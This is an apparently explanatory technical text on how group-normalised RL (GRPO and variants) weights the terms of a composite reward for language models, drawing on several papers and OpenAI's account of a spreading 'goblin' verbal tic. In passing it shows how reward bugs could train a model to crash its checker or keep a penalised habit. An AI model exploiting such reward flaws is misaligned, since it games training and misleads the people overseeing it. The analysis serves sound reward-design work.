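A prompt is *tied* if all its rollouts have the same correctness score. Suppose 60% of the company's prompts are tied and half the answers in every group parse, independently of correctness. The format term then has a share of 100% on the tied prompts and 1% on the rest, or about 60% on average. It therefore accounts for more of the advantage than correctness does, even though its nominal weight is one tenth as large.

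Sixty per cent is high but plausible. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts agree, leaving the group tied, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 maths problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model's solve rate on each problem as $p$. They calculated that 59% of groups would be tied with four rollouts per problem, 44% with eight, and 17% even with 64. About 11% of the problems would produce tied groups at any group size, because the model had solved them in all or none of its 64 recorded attempts.

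The proportion also changes during training. In a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, it rose towards one as the policy mastered its prompts and more groups became all correct. As the policy gets better at the main task, more of the remaining signal can come from the small terms, but only where those terms still vary. If half of the company's tied prompts were also tied on format, those groups would produce no update, and the format term's average share over the remaining groups would be about 43%.

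### The argument that a small weight is harmless

Designers often give a secondary term a small weight so that it can break ties without competing with the main goal. Their reasoning can be spelled out as follows, leaving banned sources aside:

1. The format term can change a rollout's reward by at most 0.1, while correctness changes it by 1.
2. A right answer therefore always earns more than a wrong one.
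3. A difference in reward moves the policy in proportion to its size.
4. So the format term can move the policy at most a tenth as much as correctness.

The first two claims are true. The third holds for differences within one group, but not for differences in separate groups, because each group has its own divisor. A difference of 0.1 on one prompt can move the policy as much as a difference of 1 on another, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

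Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, prove this for a reward designed with just this kind of safeguard. They train a model without reference answers. A response that agrees with the majority answer in its group earns 1, and any other response earns −1. The majority responses then receive a small adjustment $\lambda b_i$, which favours, for example, those the model wrote with more confidence. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the adjustment is never larger than 0.05, so every majority response earns at least 0.95. In a group where all the responses agree, the advantage is

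$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\, d_i}{\lambda\, s + \epsilon},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between $b_i$ and the group's average, $s$ is the standard deviation of these adjustment scores and $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant that trainers add to the denominator. Apart from that constant, $\lambda$ cancels. The constant is one millionth in their software, so if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, $\lambda$ would have to fall to two millionths before the advantages even halved.

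In groups with some disagreement, $\lambda$ generally does not cancel. Suppose four of eight responses agree with the majority, two with an adjustment of +0.05 and two with −0.05. The adjustment's share is about 0.1%, compared with 100% when all eight agree. All eight may also agree on a wrong answer.

This cancellation makes their training results harder to interpret. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 25.5% on four benchmarks after training on majority agreement alone. It averaged about 27.5% with either of two adjustments based on the model's own token probabilities, and 26.0% with random adjustments. Part of the gain could therefore come from giving unanimous groups any variation, and the confidence intervals for the better adjustment's advantage over majority agreement alone and over random adjustments both include zero. On a larger model, one adjustment made no difference to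 the average and the other lowered it.

As a closer control, Gwak and Ritter suggest computing the adjustments as usual and then shuffling them among the majority responses in each group. This keeps the advantages the same size and breaks only their link to particular responses. They also caution that the size of the parameter change depends on the gradients, the limits on step size and the KL penalty as well as the advantages. An advantage share of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the change in the weights comes from that term.

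### Correct answers with negative advantages

Suppose all eight of the company's answers are right and seven of them parse. Seven rewards are 1.1 and one is 1.0, so the mean is 1.0875 and the standard deviation is about 0.0331. The unparsed answer has an advantage of

$$\frac{1.0 - 1.0875}{0.0331} = -\sqrt 7 \approx -2.65,$$

and the other seven have about +0.38 each. Software that divides by $G-1$ would give −2.47 instead.

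If all eight answers in a group are right and one is in the wrong format, that one gets an advantage of $-\sqrt 7$, the lowest possible in a group of eight. A single wrong answer among seven right ones would get the same value if the format were constant, so the trainer pushes down a right answer in the wrong format as hard as it would push down a wrong answer. In a group of 16, the lone exception gets $-\sqrt{15}$, or −3.87. If all eight answers are wrong and only one parses, that one gets $+\sqrt 7$, so the trainer pushes it up as hard as it would a lone right answer.

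Whether this is a problem depends on the term. The company's application can't display an answer it can't parse, so it's reasonable to discourage unparseable answers. But if the eighth answer differed from the other seven only in leaving the confidence field blank, the trainer would discourage it just as strongly, even though the answer is good and nobody reads that field.

A right answer can also have a negative advantage when some of the others are wrong. Write $p$ for the fraction of answers that are right, $w$ for the weight of the small term, $f_i$ for this answer's score on it and $\bar f$ for the group's average score. With correctness at weight 1, a right answer falls below the mean reward when

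$$1 - p < w\,(\bar f - f_i).$$

With a weight of 0.1, a right answer that doesn't parse can have a negative advantage only if more than 90% of the group is right. This can't happen in a mixed group of eight, but it can in a group of 16. If 15 of the 16 answers are right and the only answer that doesn't parse is one of those 15, its advantage is about −0.13.

*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo et al., 2026) raises this problem for models that write mathematical proofs, which a program then checks. It states that a correct proof can get a negative advantage exactly when the correct proofs average less reward than the whole group, but that condition is sufficient, not necessary. In the group of 16, the right answers average 1.09 and the whole group averages 1.03, yet one right answer still has a negative advantage. The problem is therefore more common than the paper's condition implies.

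Their experiment weighted brevity and avoiding repetition as heavily as correctness. A proof earned 1 if it was correct and −1 if it wasn't, plus a score between −1 and 1 for each of the other two terms. A long, repetitive correct proof could therefore earn less than an incorrect one that was short and not repetitive. The table compares three versions of an 8-billion-parameter prover: one trained on correctness alone, one trained on the full sum with ordinary GRPO, and one trained with a modified advantage. When few attempts at a problem succeed, correctness alone determines the sign of the modified advantage, and the other terms determine its size. The results are averages over ten runs.

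| Training | Easiest benchmark, % proved | Olympiad problems solved | Olympiad, average tokens | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 84.8 | 61 | 28,693 | 27 |
| Full sum, ordinary GRPO | 83.2 | 59 | 14,906 | 24 |
| Full sum, modified advantage | 85.3 | 62 | 15,632 | 31 |

Adding the extra terms nearly halved the length of the Olympiad proofs but slightly reduced the number that were correct. The modified advantage kept most of the reduction in length without losing correct proofs. This fits the theory, but it isn't a clean test because Yan and colleagues trained each version on the mixture of easy and hard problems that suited it best, so the modified version saw a larger proportion of hard problems. They also used the ordinary formula instead of the modified one on problems with a high success rate, where a correct proof can still have a negative advantage.

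### Constant and nearly constant terms

A term can also have a large nominal weight and no influence, because subtracting the group mean removes any reward that all the rollouts in the group share. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) proves this for a reward that consists of correctness plus an extra term that settles at a constant value. Raising the weight of such a term from 0.1 to 100 would not change how the policy trains.

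The proof requires the term to be exactly constant, so it doesn't cover a format term when the model has only nearly mastered the format. Suppose 99% of the company's answers parse, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of eight doesn't is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%. If exactly one answer in a group fails to parse and the rest of the reward is the same for all eight, that answer gets an advantage of $-\sqrt 7$. The format term would supply the entire update in such a group, even though its average score would be close to the maximum.

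### Noise

Measurement error behaves like another term in the sum. Many rewards come from a model that scores answers on a continuous scale, and those scores are partly noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write such a score as a true value plus an error with variance $\tau^2$. The error's share of the variance is then roughly

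$$\frac{\tau^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true value}) + \tau^2}.$$

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt where the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.3, errors supply 10% of the variance in reward. On a prompt where the answers are nearly equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.05, errors supply 80%. Group normalisation gives both groups advantages of the same overall size, so the mostly random ranking counts as much as the mostly accurate one. Over the two prompts together, errors supply 45% of the variance in the advantages. Without dividing by each group's standard deviation, they would supply about 18%, because the second group would produce much smaller advantages.

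Li and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a learned quality score, with and without the division. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts. They also tried two rewards that combine quality with a measure of how much an answer differs from the others in its group. Across the three rewards, dropping the division improved five of the six quality scores, and the sixth fell by 0.9 points, well within its margin of error. On maths problems with a reliable right-or-wrong reward, the division made little difference, as they expected.

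### Removing the standard deviation

One way to avoid the cancellation is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean, as in the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, so a difference of 0.1 in reward is a difference of 0.1 in advantage on every prompt. In the company's example with 60% of prompts tied, the advantages in the tied groups shrink from ±1 to ±0.05. Pooled over all prompts, the format term's share of the variance falls from about 60% to about 2.4%. A correct answer can still have a negative advantage, but in the all-correct group that advantage is −0.0875 instead of −2.65.

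Removing the division scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so each term's share within the group stays the same. A term that varies more than another on most prompts still dominates. Ichihara and colleagues found this when they also ran Dr. GRPO on the translation task. The model that had stopped writing Japanese under GRPO still gained readability and lost accuracy under Dr. GRPO, though less of each. The judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 42.6% of the time.

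Their own method, like GDPO, divides each term by its own standard deviation before adding the terms together. This kept the translations accurate, but they tested it without applying weights after the division. In that form, it would cancel a 0.1 format weight on every prompt where the format varies.

The change also affects which prompts the policy learns most from. Bay and Yearick show this for a reward that is only right or wrong. If $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation and $\Delta$ is the direction that favours its right answers over its wrong ones, one update on a prompt is

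$$\text{with the division: } \sigma\,\Delta, \qquad \text{without it: } \sigma^2\,\Delta.$$

For eight rollouts, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when four are right and 0.33 when only one is. With division by $\sigma$, the coefficient for the harder prompt is therefore 66% of the coefficient for the evenly split one. Without the division, it is 44%. Dropping the division moves training away from prompts the model nearly always or nearly never solves. On the collection of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups, problems with a solve rate below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. With eight rollouts the difference was much smaller, at 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it.

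Neither allocation is clearly better. Without the division, training maximises average accuracy, so a gain of one percentage point counts the same on every prompt. With the division and large groups, a one-point gain on a prompt solved 5% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as on one solved half the time. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached a 99% solve rate with the division and 88% without it. Their simulated policy had a separate parameter for each prompt, so unlike a language model, it could not transfer what it learned between prompts. Dropping the division also at least halves each update unless the trainer raises the learning rate, and the smaller updates could explain part of the gap.

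Another option is to keep the division and remove the tied groups. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples others in their place. With a composite reward, the filter has to be based on correctness. If it is based on whether the total reward varies, a format term can keep tied groups in the training data and will determine all of their advantage. Sampling replacement groups also takes more computation, and in the simulation DAPO needed 3.5 times as many samples. Mahrooghi and colleagues avoid some of this extra sampling by training a small network to predict in advance which questions will get both right and wrong answers. They did this to speed up training, but having fewer tied groups should also reduce the influence of small terms.

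Dropping the division seems the better default for a reward with small secondary terms, because the nominal weights then have roughly the effect their designer intended. The case for dropping it is weaker when correctness is the only term and the hardest prompts matter most, because there are no small weights to protect.

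## Terms that are zero on much of the data

Group normalisation removes any score that all the rollouts on a prompt share, and for many terms that shared score is zero. The question-answering company's banned-source penalty is zero on almost every prompt because the model almost never cites a banned source. A correctness term can be zero on just as many prompts because the questions are too hard. Neither term contributes to the update on those prompts. This is fine for the penalty, since the model is already behaving as intended, but it is a problem for correctness because the model still needs to learn to answer those questions.

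### Five causes of a zero

| Why the term is zero | Example | Pattern in the logs | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not apply to the prompt | A code-test score on a history question | Zero on all prompts of some types, varied on others | Marking it as not applicable |
| The policy always fails | Correctness on questions far beyond the model | Zero on hard prompts, but the reference answer scores 1 | Easier tasks, partial credit or more attempts |
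| A penalty is never triggered | No answer cites a banned source | Zero everywhere, but a planted violation scores 1 | Often nothing, if violations are as rare in use as in training |
| The checker is broken | The parser looks for a tag that the prompt no longer requests | Zero even for a reference answer or a planted violation | Repairing the code and rescoring |
| The value is missing | A grading service times out and the code writes 0 | Zeros cluster around errors, and rescoring an answer changes its score | Retrying, or dropping the rollout from its group |

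When any one of these causes affects a whole batch, the term's mean and standard deviation are both zero, so an auditor can't identify the cause from those two numbers. An auditor learns more by splitting the log by type of prompt and by giving the checker an answer whose score is already known. If a reference answer scores zero on correctness, the fault is in the checker, not the model.

No single fix works for all five. Raising the weight never helps, since zero times any weight is still zero. Filtering out the affected prompts saves computation if the model can't yet solve them, but it removes the evidence of the bug if the checker is broken. Easier questions can help a policy that always fails, but they don't fix a grading service that times out.

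Missing values do the most damage when they affect only part of a group. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right, but the grader times out on one and its score is stored as zero. That answer gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong one. If the grader times out on all eight, they all get the same reward and the error has no effect on the update.

### How a training library marks a term that does not apply

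As of June 2026, a scoring function in Hugging Face's trainer can return `None` when it does not apply to a rollout, and the trainer then leaves it out of that rollout's total. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library's own accuracy check returns `None` when it can't parse the reference answer, so the model isn't marked wrong because of a bad answer key.

If a term doesn't apply to a prompt, all the rollouts for that prompt get `None`, which has the same effect on their advantages as giving them all zero. Using `None` makes the log clearer. Suppose 5% of prompts ask for code and the model solves 60% of them. The code score averages 0.6 over those prompts, but 0.03 if the log counts a zero for every other prompt.

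Returning `None` is riskier when it affects only some rollouts in a group, because leaving a term out of a sum is the same as adding zero. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a right answer to a maths problem scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Suppose seven of eight answers are wrong, the eighth crashes the checker, and the checker returns `None` for it. If the other terms are equal, the eighth answer has the highest total in its group and gets an advantage of +2.65, so training would teach the model to crash the checker. Dropping the rollout before computing the group's mean would avoid this.

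The same example also contains a broken checker. It trains on maths and programming problems, with a scoring function for each. The programming problems have the label "code", but their scoring function tests for "coding". As printed, that function therefore returns `None` on every prompt, and no function scores the programming half of the data. The mistake is easy to miss because `None` is the right result on the maths prompts.

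### The active rate

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, define a measure of how often a reward can teach anything, which is the fraction of prompts on which it varies between rollouts. Applied to a single term, this is the term's *active rate*:

$$\eta_k = \Pr_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G}) > 0\big].$$

If each rollout independently scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, this is one minus the chance of a tie:

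$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With a success rate of 1% and eight rollouts per group, the chance that all eight fail is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. The term provides a signal in only about 8% of groups, and in 97% of those exactly one rollout succeeds. The table gives the active rate for other cases.

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
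| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

These figures assume that every prompt has the same success rate, which gives the highest active rate for a given average. If the model instead solves 2% of the prompts half the time and never solves the rest, the average success rate is still 1%, but with eight rollouts the active rate is only about 2%. If it always solves 1% of the prompts and never solves the others, the active rate is zero. An auditor therefore has to count active groups, because their number can't be inferred from the term's average.

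Common log entries don't supply that count. Hugging Face's trainer logs the fraction of samples whose total reward has no spread. According to its documentation, all answers to such a prompt are correct or all are incorrect, which is true if correctness is the only term. In the company's reward, eight wrong answers can differ in format, so the log would not count them as tied. A standard deviation over a whole batch can also mislead. A term that is 1 for every rollout on half the prompts and 0 for every rollout on the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5 but an active rate of zero.

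### When the whole reward is tied

If one term is tied across a group of rollouts, the other terms can still produce an update, but if the total reward is tied, every advantage in the group is zero and the rollouts are wasted.

In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this waste while training two small models to call software tools. Only about 20% of prompts produced any difference in reward. At eight rollouts per prompt, getting one informative group of eight would take 40 rollouts. They had already filtered the data for one of the models to remove tasks that were too easy or too hard. They conclude that filtering once before training is unreliable, because prompts become informative or uninformative as the policy changes.

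They filter during training instead. Once a model got every rollout on a prompt right, it usually did so again on the next pass through the data, with a probability above 80% for single-exchange tasks and above 90% for longer conversations during most of training. Their trainer therefore skips prompts that the model solved every time on the previous pass. It also computes each update from only some of the rollouts, chosen for the largest spread in reward. With both changes, the two models reached comparable performance 1.7 and 2.6 times as fast. These figures don't separate the effect of skipping prompts from that of using fewer rollouts per update, which matters a great deal because an update took three to five times as much computation as generating the rollouts. They also report that sampling replacements for tied groups, as DAPO does, significantly increased training time.

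In a composite reward, a term that is always zero can disable the skipping rule. The rule skips a prompt only after every rollout has earned the maximum possible reward. The company's maximum is 1.2, which includes 0.1 for filling in the confidence field. If the model never fills in that field, no rollout reaches the maximum, and the trainer never skips a prompt.

Another remedy is to give some prompts more rollouts than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive how much random noise each prompt adds to the update. Under their assumptions, including a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, the variance of the size of a prompt's gradient is proportional to

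$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}$$

for $n$ rollouts, when the baseline is the average of the other rollouts. They predict each prompt's success rate from recent results on similar prompts and then allocate rollouts to minimise the total variance. This gave better results than an equal allocation on several benchmarks.

The formula favours prompts that the policy solves about half the time. If 16 rollouts are shared between a prompt solved 50% of the time and one solved 1% of the time, total variance is smallest when the first gets about 13 and the second about 3. The chance of seeing any success on the harder prompt is then 3.0%, compared with 7.7% under an even split. A prompt that the policy never solves adds no variance, because it contributes nothing to the update. Minimising variance therefore uses existing signal well but does little to find more. The predicted success rates also need frequent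 updating, because the actual rates change after every policy update.

### When the policy never succeeds

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) object in *ExTra* that filtering discards the hard problems, from which a strong model could learn the most. When every attempt in a group fails, their method takes a partial solution from one of them, choosing one that the model wrote with little uncertainty about each next token, and generates new endings from there. Uncertainty correlates only weakly (−0.23) with the chance of finishing correctly, although it predicted better than 20 alternatives.

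On its own, restarting from partial solutions raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by only 0.9 points over GRPO, and lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.2 points. The full method raised these two measures by 4.9 and 6.8 points, partly through a bonus for correct solutions that differ from earlier ones. That bonus addresses groups in which every answer is right. The trainer adds it after group normalisation, so its coefficient doesn't cancel as a format weight would.

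Progress is harder when the policy has no successes in any group. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded. The researchers tried ordinary training with a right-or-wrong reward, two methods that score intermediate steps and one that encourages varied attempts. None of these methods worked, though all of them did on a graph with three short branches, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

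The step-scoring methods failed because they score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventually succeeding, and that change is always zero if no continuation succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh then estimated the chance of success with two helper models that solved the task about 65% and 85% of the time. This made 50% to 60% of the step scores non-zero, but the trained model still didn't learn the task and often repeated characters or words.

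Replacing half the training data with an easier task, graphs with five branches of five nodes, worked. The model learned those and then the original graphs, with the right-or-wrong reward unchanged. The choice of easier task mattered a lot. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often explored two branches and then answered, which is useless on a graph with ten. When the easy paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model was solving only the easy half of the data. This evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task, so the right mixture for another task has to be found by trial and error.

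Liu, Xu and colleagues keep the hard problems and give partial credit. Before training, another model breaks each problem into $m$ smaller questions with answers that a program can check. When the policy gets fewer than half its attempts right, it must answer the smaller questions on the way to the final answer. Let $\Pi_i$ be 1 if the first $i$ sub-answers are all right and 0 otherwise. The reward is

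$$\frac12\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \Pi_i \;+\; \frac12\,\Pi_m\,\mathbf{1}[\text{final answer right}].$$

With four sub-questions, a rollout that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, even if it guesses the fourth correctly. Two rollouts with wrong final answers can now have different rewards, which makes the group active. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 65.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for ordinary GRPO. Selecting the hard problems by fixed difficulty labels instead of current performance reduced the average to 58.9%, which supports the case against filtering only once. The method requires problems that break into checkable steps, and the trainer must generate a second group of rollouts for every hard prompt.

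Their next training stage scores the quality of the reasoning only in correct answers. Such a gated term is zero wherever the policy fails, so it adds little signal on hard problems until the model starts to solve them. Average accuracy was 66.4% when they trained the two stages in sequence and 61.0% when they mixed them from the start.

### When a rare hit counts too much

A term that rarely fires can have too much influence when it does. Some methods, including GDPO, normalise each term separately before adding the terms together. Suppose a 0-or-1 term scores 1 on a single rollout out of sixteen. Its mean is 1/16 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1/16)(15/16)} = \sqrt{15}/16$, so the hit scores

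$$\frac{15/16}{\sqrt{15}/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$$

standard deviations above the mean. The other fifteen rollouts score −0.26 each. Software that divides by $G-1$ would give the hit 3.75. In general a lone hit scores $\sqrt{G-1}$, so a larger group makes it more extreme.

Suppose eight of sixteen answers are right and one of the right ones cites a banned source. Ignoring format and confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and citing a banned source subtracts 1. With ordinary group normalisation, the answer with the banned source has a total of 0 and an advantage of −0.88, the same as a wrong answer. If each term is normalised separately, that answer gets +1 for being correct and −3.87 for the citation, a total of −2.87, while a wrong answer gets −0.74. The company set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, but separate normalisation makes the advantage of the answer with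 the banned source nearly four times as negative as that of a wrong answer.

Averaged over many groups, normalising each term separately gives a rare term more weight without making it dominant. For example, a term might fire in 1% of rollouts while correctness is at 50%, both with weight 1 and groups of sixteen. Before normalisation, the rare term's average variance within a group is about 4% of that of correctness. Afterwards it is about 15%, because the term has a variance of 1 in the 15% of groups where it fires and zero elsewhere. Strongly reinforcing a rare hit is useful when it is the first correct answer to a hard question, but harmful when the checker has made a mistake, because it reinforces an error.

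### Rare large penalties and the critic

Under PPO, the critic has to predict the reward, and a rare large penalty is hard to predict. Suppose a rollout normally earns 1, but one in a thousand also triggers a penalty of 100, and nothing in the prompt shows which one. A critic trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, which is 0.9. An ordinary rollout then has an advantage of +0.1, and a penalised one has an advantage of −99.9.

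A batch of 256 rollouts has a 77% chance of containing no penalty. In those batches every reward is 1, so the critic's prediction rises towards 1. When a penalty does occur, each rollout's contribution to the critic's gradient is proportional to its error. At a prediction of 0.9, the penalised rollout pushes the prediction down by 99.9 units, while the other 255 together push it up by 25.5. The critic uses the same parameters for every prompt, so this correction can also lower its predictions where no penalty was likely. Ordinary rollouts then earn more than the critic predicts, and the policy is trained on misleading advantages until the critic recovers.

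Many PPO implementations also divide the advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. A single penalty raises that standard deviation to about 6.2, so a one-point difference between a right and a wrong answer shrinks to 0.16. The policy then learns almost nothing from that batch apart from the penalty. How much the penalty disrupts a real critic depends on the critic's learning rate and on whether the trainer limits large errors.

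Capping the penalty at, say, 5 makes the critic easier to train but changes the incentive. A habit that triggers the penalty once in a thousand rollouts lowered the average reward by 0.1 before the cap, and now lowers it by 0.005. If the habit also raises accuracy by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to the average reward, training with the cap will favour it.

### Does a mostly zero term affect only its own data?

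Zero adds nothing, so it may seem that a term can affect only the prompts where it is not zero. A designer could argue:

1. On a prompt where the term is zero for every rollout, it adds nothing to the advantages.
2. The update from that prompt is therefore the same as it would be without the term.
3. So the term doesn't change how the policy behaves on such prompts.

With group normalisation, the claims about advantages and the update are true for a policy with given parameters. But the conclusion about behaviour doesn't follow, because the policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, and an update on one prompt can change its answers to others.

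OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an apparent example. ChatGPT offered several personalities, including Nerdy, which was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. A reward term encouraged this style, and the trainer applied it only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times and asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions each as responses in the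 rest of ChatGPT.

The personality's instructions could explain part of this. To see whether training contributed, OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that didn't. The reward term for the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

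OpenAI then tracked the words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. Without the instructions, the words were rare to begin with, so the absolute rise was much smaller, but the reward term was not applied there. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. It also describes a feedback loop in which outputs with the tic become examples for later fine-tuning and make the model still more likely to produce it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further searches turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

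OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward term from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress the mentions.

The account is good evidence that the reward favoured the words. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 favouring the words. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more out of 21 would favour the words only about 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in score, so it isn't clear how strong the incentive was. The 2.5% is a share of ChatGPT's responses to users, and the term may have applied to a larger or smaller share of the training prompts.

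The evidence that the habit spread because of this term is weaker. OpenAI reports no run that removed only this reward. Another term that favoured whimsical language everywhere could also produce parallel rises in both conditions. OpenAI's account also doesn't separate the effect of shared parameters from the effect of reused outputs, and its fix addressed both. Still, spread from the Nerdy training seems the most likely explanation, because it fits both the concentration of the words and their parallel rise. A designer who wants to know what a term does should therefore also look at prompts where it never applies.

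### Weights that training never tests

A weight can also be wrong without affecting training, because the situation it concerns never arises during training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass and sets the weights accordingly. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and drives through it.

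Let $\phi(\xi)$ list how often a route $\xi$ crosses each kind of terrain, so that the reward is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. No training route crosses lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on the robot's behavior in training. The designer's choice of that weight therefore carries no information about what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this observation into a method for inferring the true weights $w^*$ from the weights $\tilde w$ that the designer wrote down. They assume she is more likely to write down weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

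$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

The average runs over the routes that a robot with weights $\tilde w$ would take in training, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. If two candidates for $w^*$ differ only in their weight on lava, they give $\tilde w$ the same probability. Seeing the reward therefore reduces the robot's uncertainty about grass but not about lava.

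The robot then considers a sample of plausible weights and picks the route with the best worst case. Suppose a shortcut through one square of lava saves four steps, each worth 1 point, and the plausible weights on lava are −10, 0 and 10. A robot that assumes the written weight of 0 is correct counts the shortcut as a gain of 4 points and uses it. The cautious robot goes around, because the shortcut would lose 6 points if the weight were −10.

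In simulation, the training maps had no lava and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred the weights entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even in versions where no sensor identified lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when they first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots could then mistake a lava square for a target, and inferring the weights from classified terrain was harder for the other robots.

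Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this kind of caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a large pot of gold. Their method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and it must solve a planning problem many times. The method would be difficult to apply directly to a language model, which doesn't calculate its reward when it answers a user.

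The weight has the same problem, though. If no rollout cited a banned source, the company would have trained the same model with a coefficient of −1, −100 or a mistyped +1. The typo would begin to matter when the company changed its search index, banned sources appeared in the results, and the next round of training rewarded the model for citing them.

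## Terms that reward something nothing uses

The company's confidence term, unlike the banned-source penalty, affects training on many prompts, but nobody reads the number it rewards. It is an *unused term*, one that rewards an output or behaviour that neither the deployed system nor its users or overseers rely on.

### The downstream-use test

An auditor can find terms that reward unused outputs by checking what uses each rewarded output. The format term rewards text that the application's parser reads. A politeness term would reward wording that users see. An output can also go to a later training stage that reuses the model's answers as examples, or to a monitor, a person or program that checks the model's reasoning for mistakes or misconduct. Nothing reads the field that holds the confidence number.

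Teams forget which programs or people use an output, so it helps to overwrite the output with random values and see what changes. If the company did this to the confidence field, its application would work as before and no user would notice.

To check whether the model itself uses something it wrote earlier, an auditor has to overwrite that text before the model finishes. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, trained models to restate a maths problem, list the facts and write a plan before solving it. They then took problems the models had solved, multiplied the numbers in those three sections by random factors between 2 and 5, and let the models continue from there. Accuracy fell by between 4 and 50 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, so the models use these sections.

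For a term to be useful, someone must receive the output and need the property that the term rewards. Even if the company started showing users the confidence number, the term would still be useless because it rewards any number. A model could earn the full reward by writing "7" under every answer, although that would give users no information.

### Terms that only look unused

Some terms resemble the confidence term in the logs or in the code but call for different treatment.

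| Kind of term | Example | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | Credit for any number in the confidence field | Overwriting the output changes nothing | Remove it |
| Scaffold | Credit for finding relevant documents | Accuracy suffers if the term goes early in training, but not if it goes late | Phase it out |
| Serves oversight | Credit for reasoning in one language | A named person or program reads the output | Judge it by whether it helps that reader |
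| Already satisfied | Credit for tags the model always writes | Every rollout gets the same score | Usually leave it |
| Outside the policy's control | Credit for a fast search server | The score varies even when the model does the same thing | Remove it from the reward |

A *scaffold* is a reward term that helps the policy learn something other than what the term rewards. Users of a search agent may never see which documents it found, but an agent that finds the right ones is more likely to learn to answer correctly. Dropping a scaffold or an unused term late in training may leave final accuracy unchanged, so the auditor also has to drop the term early to tell which it is.

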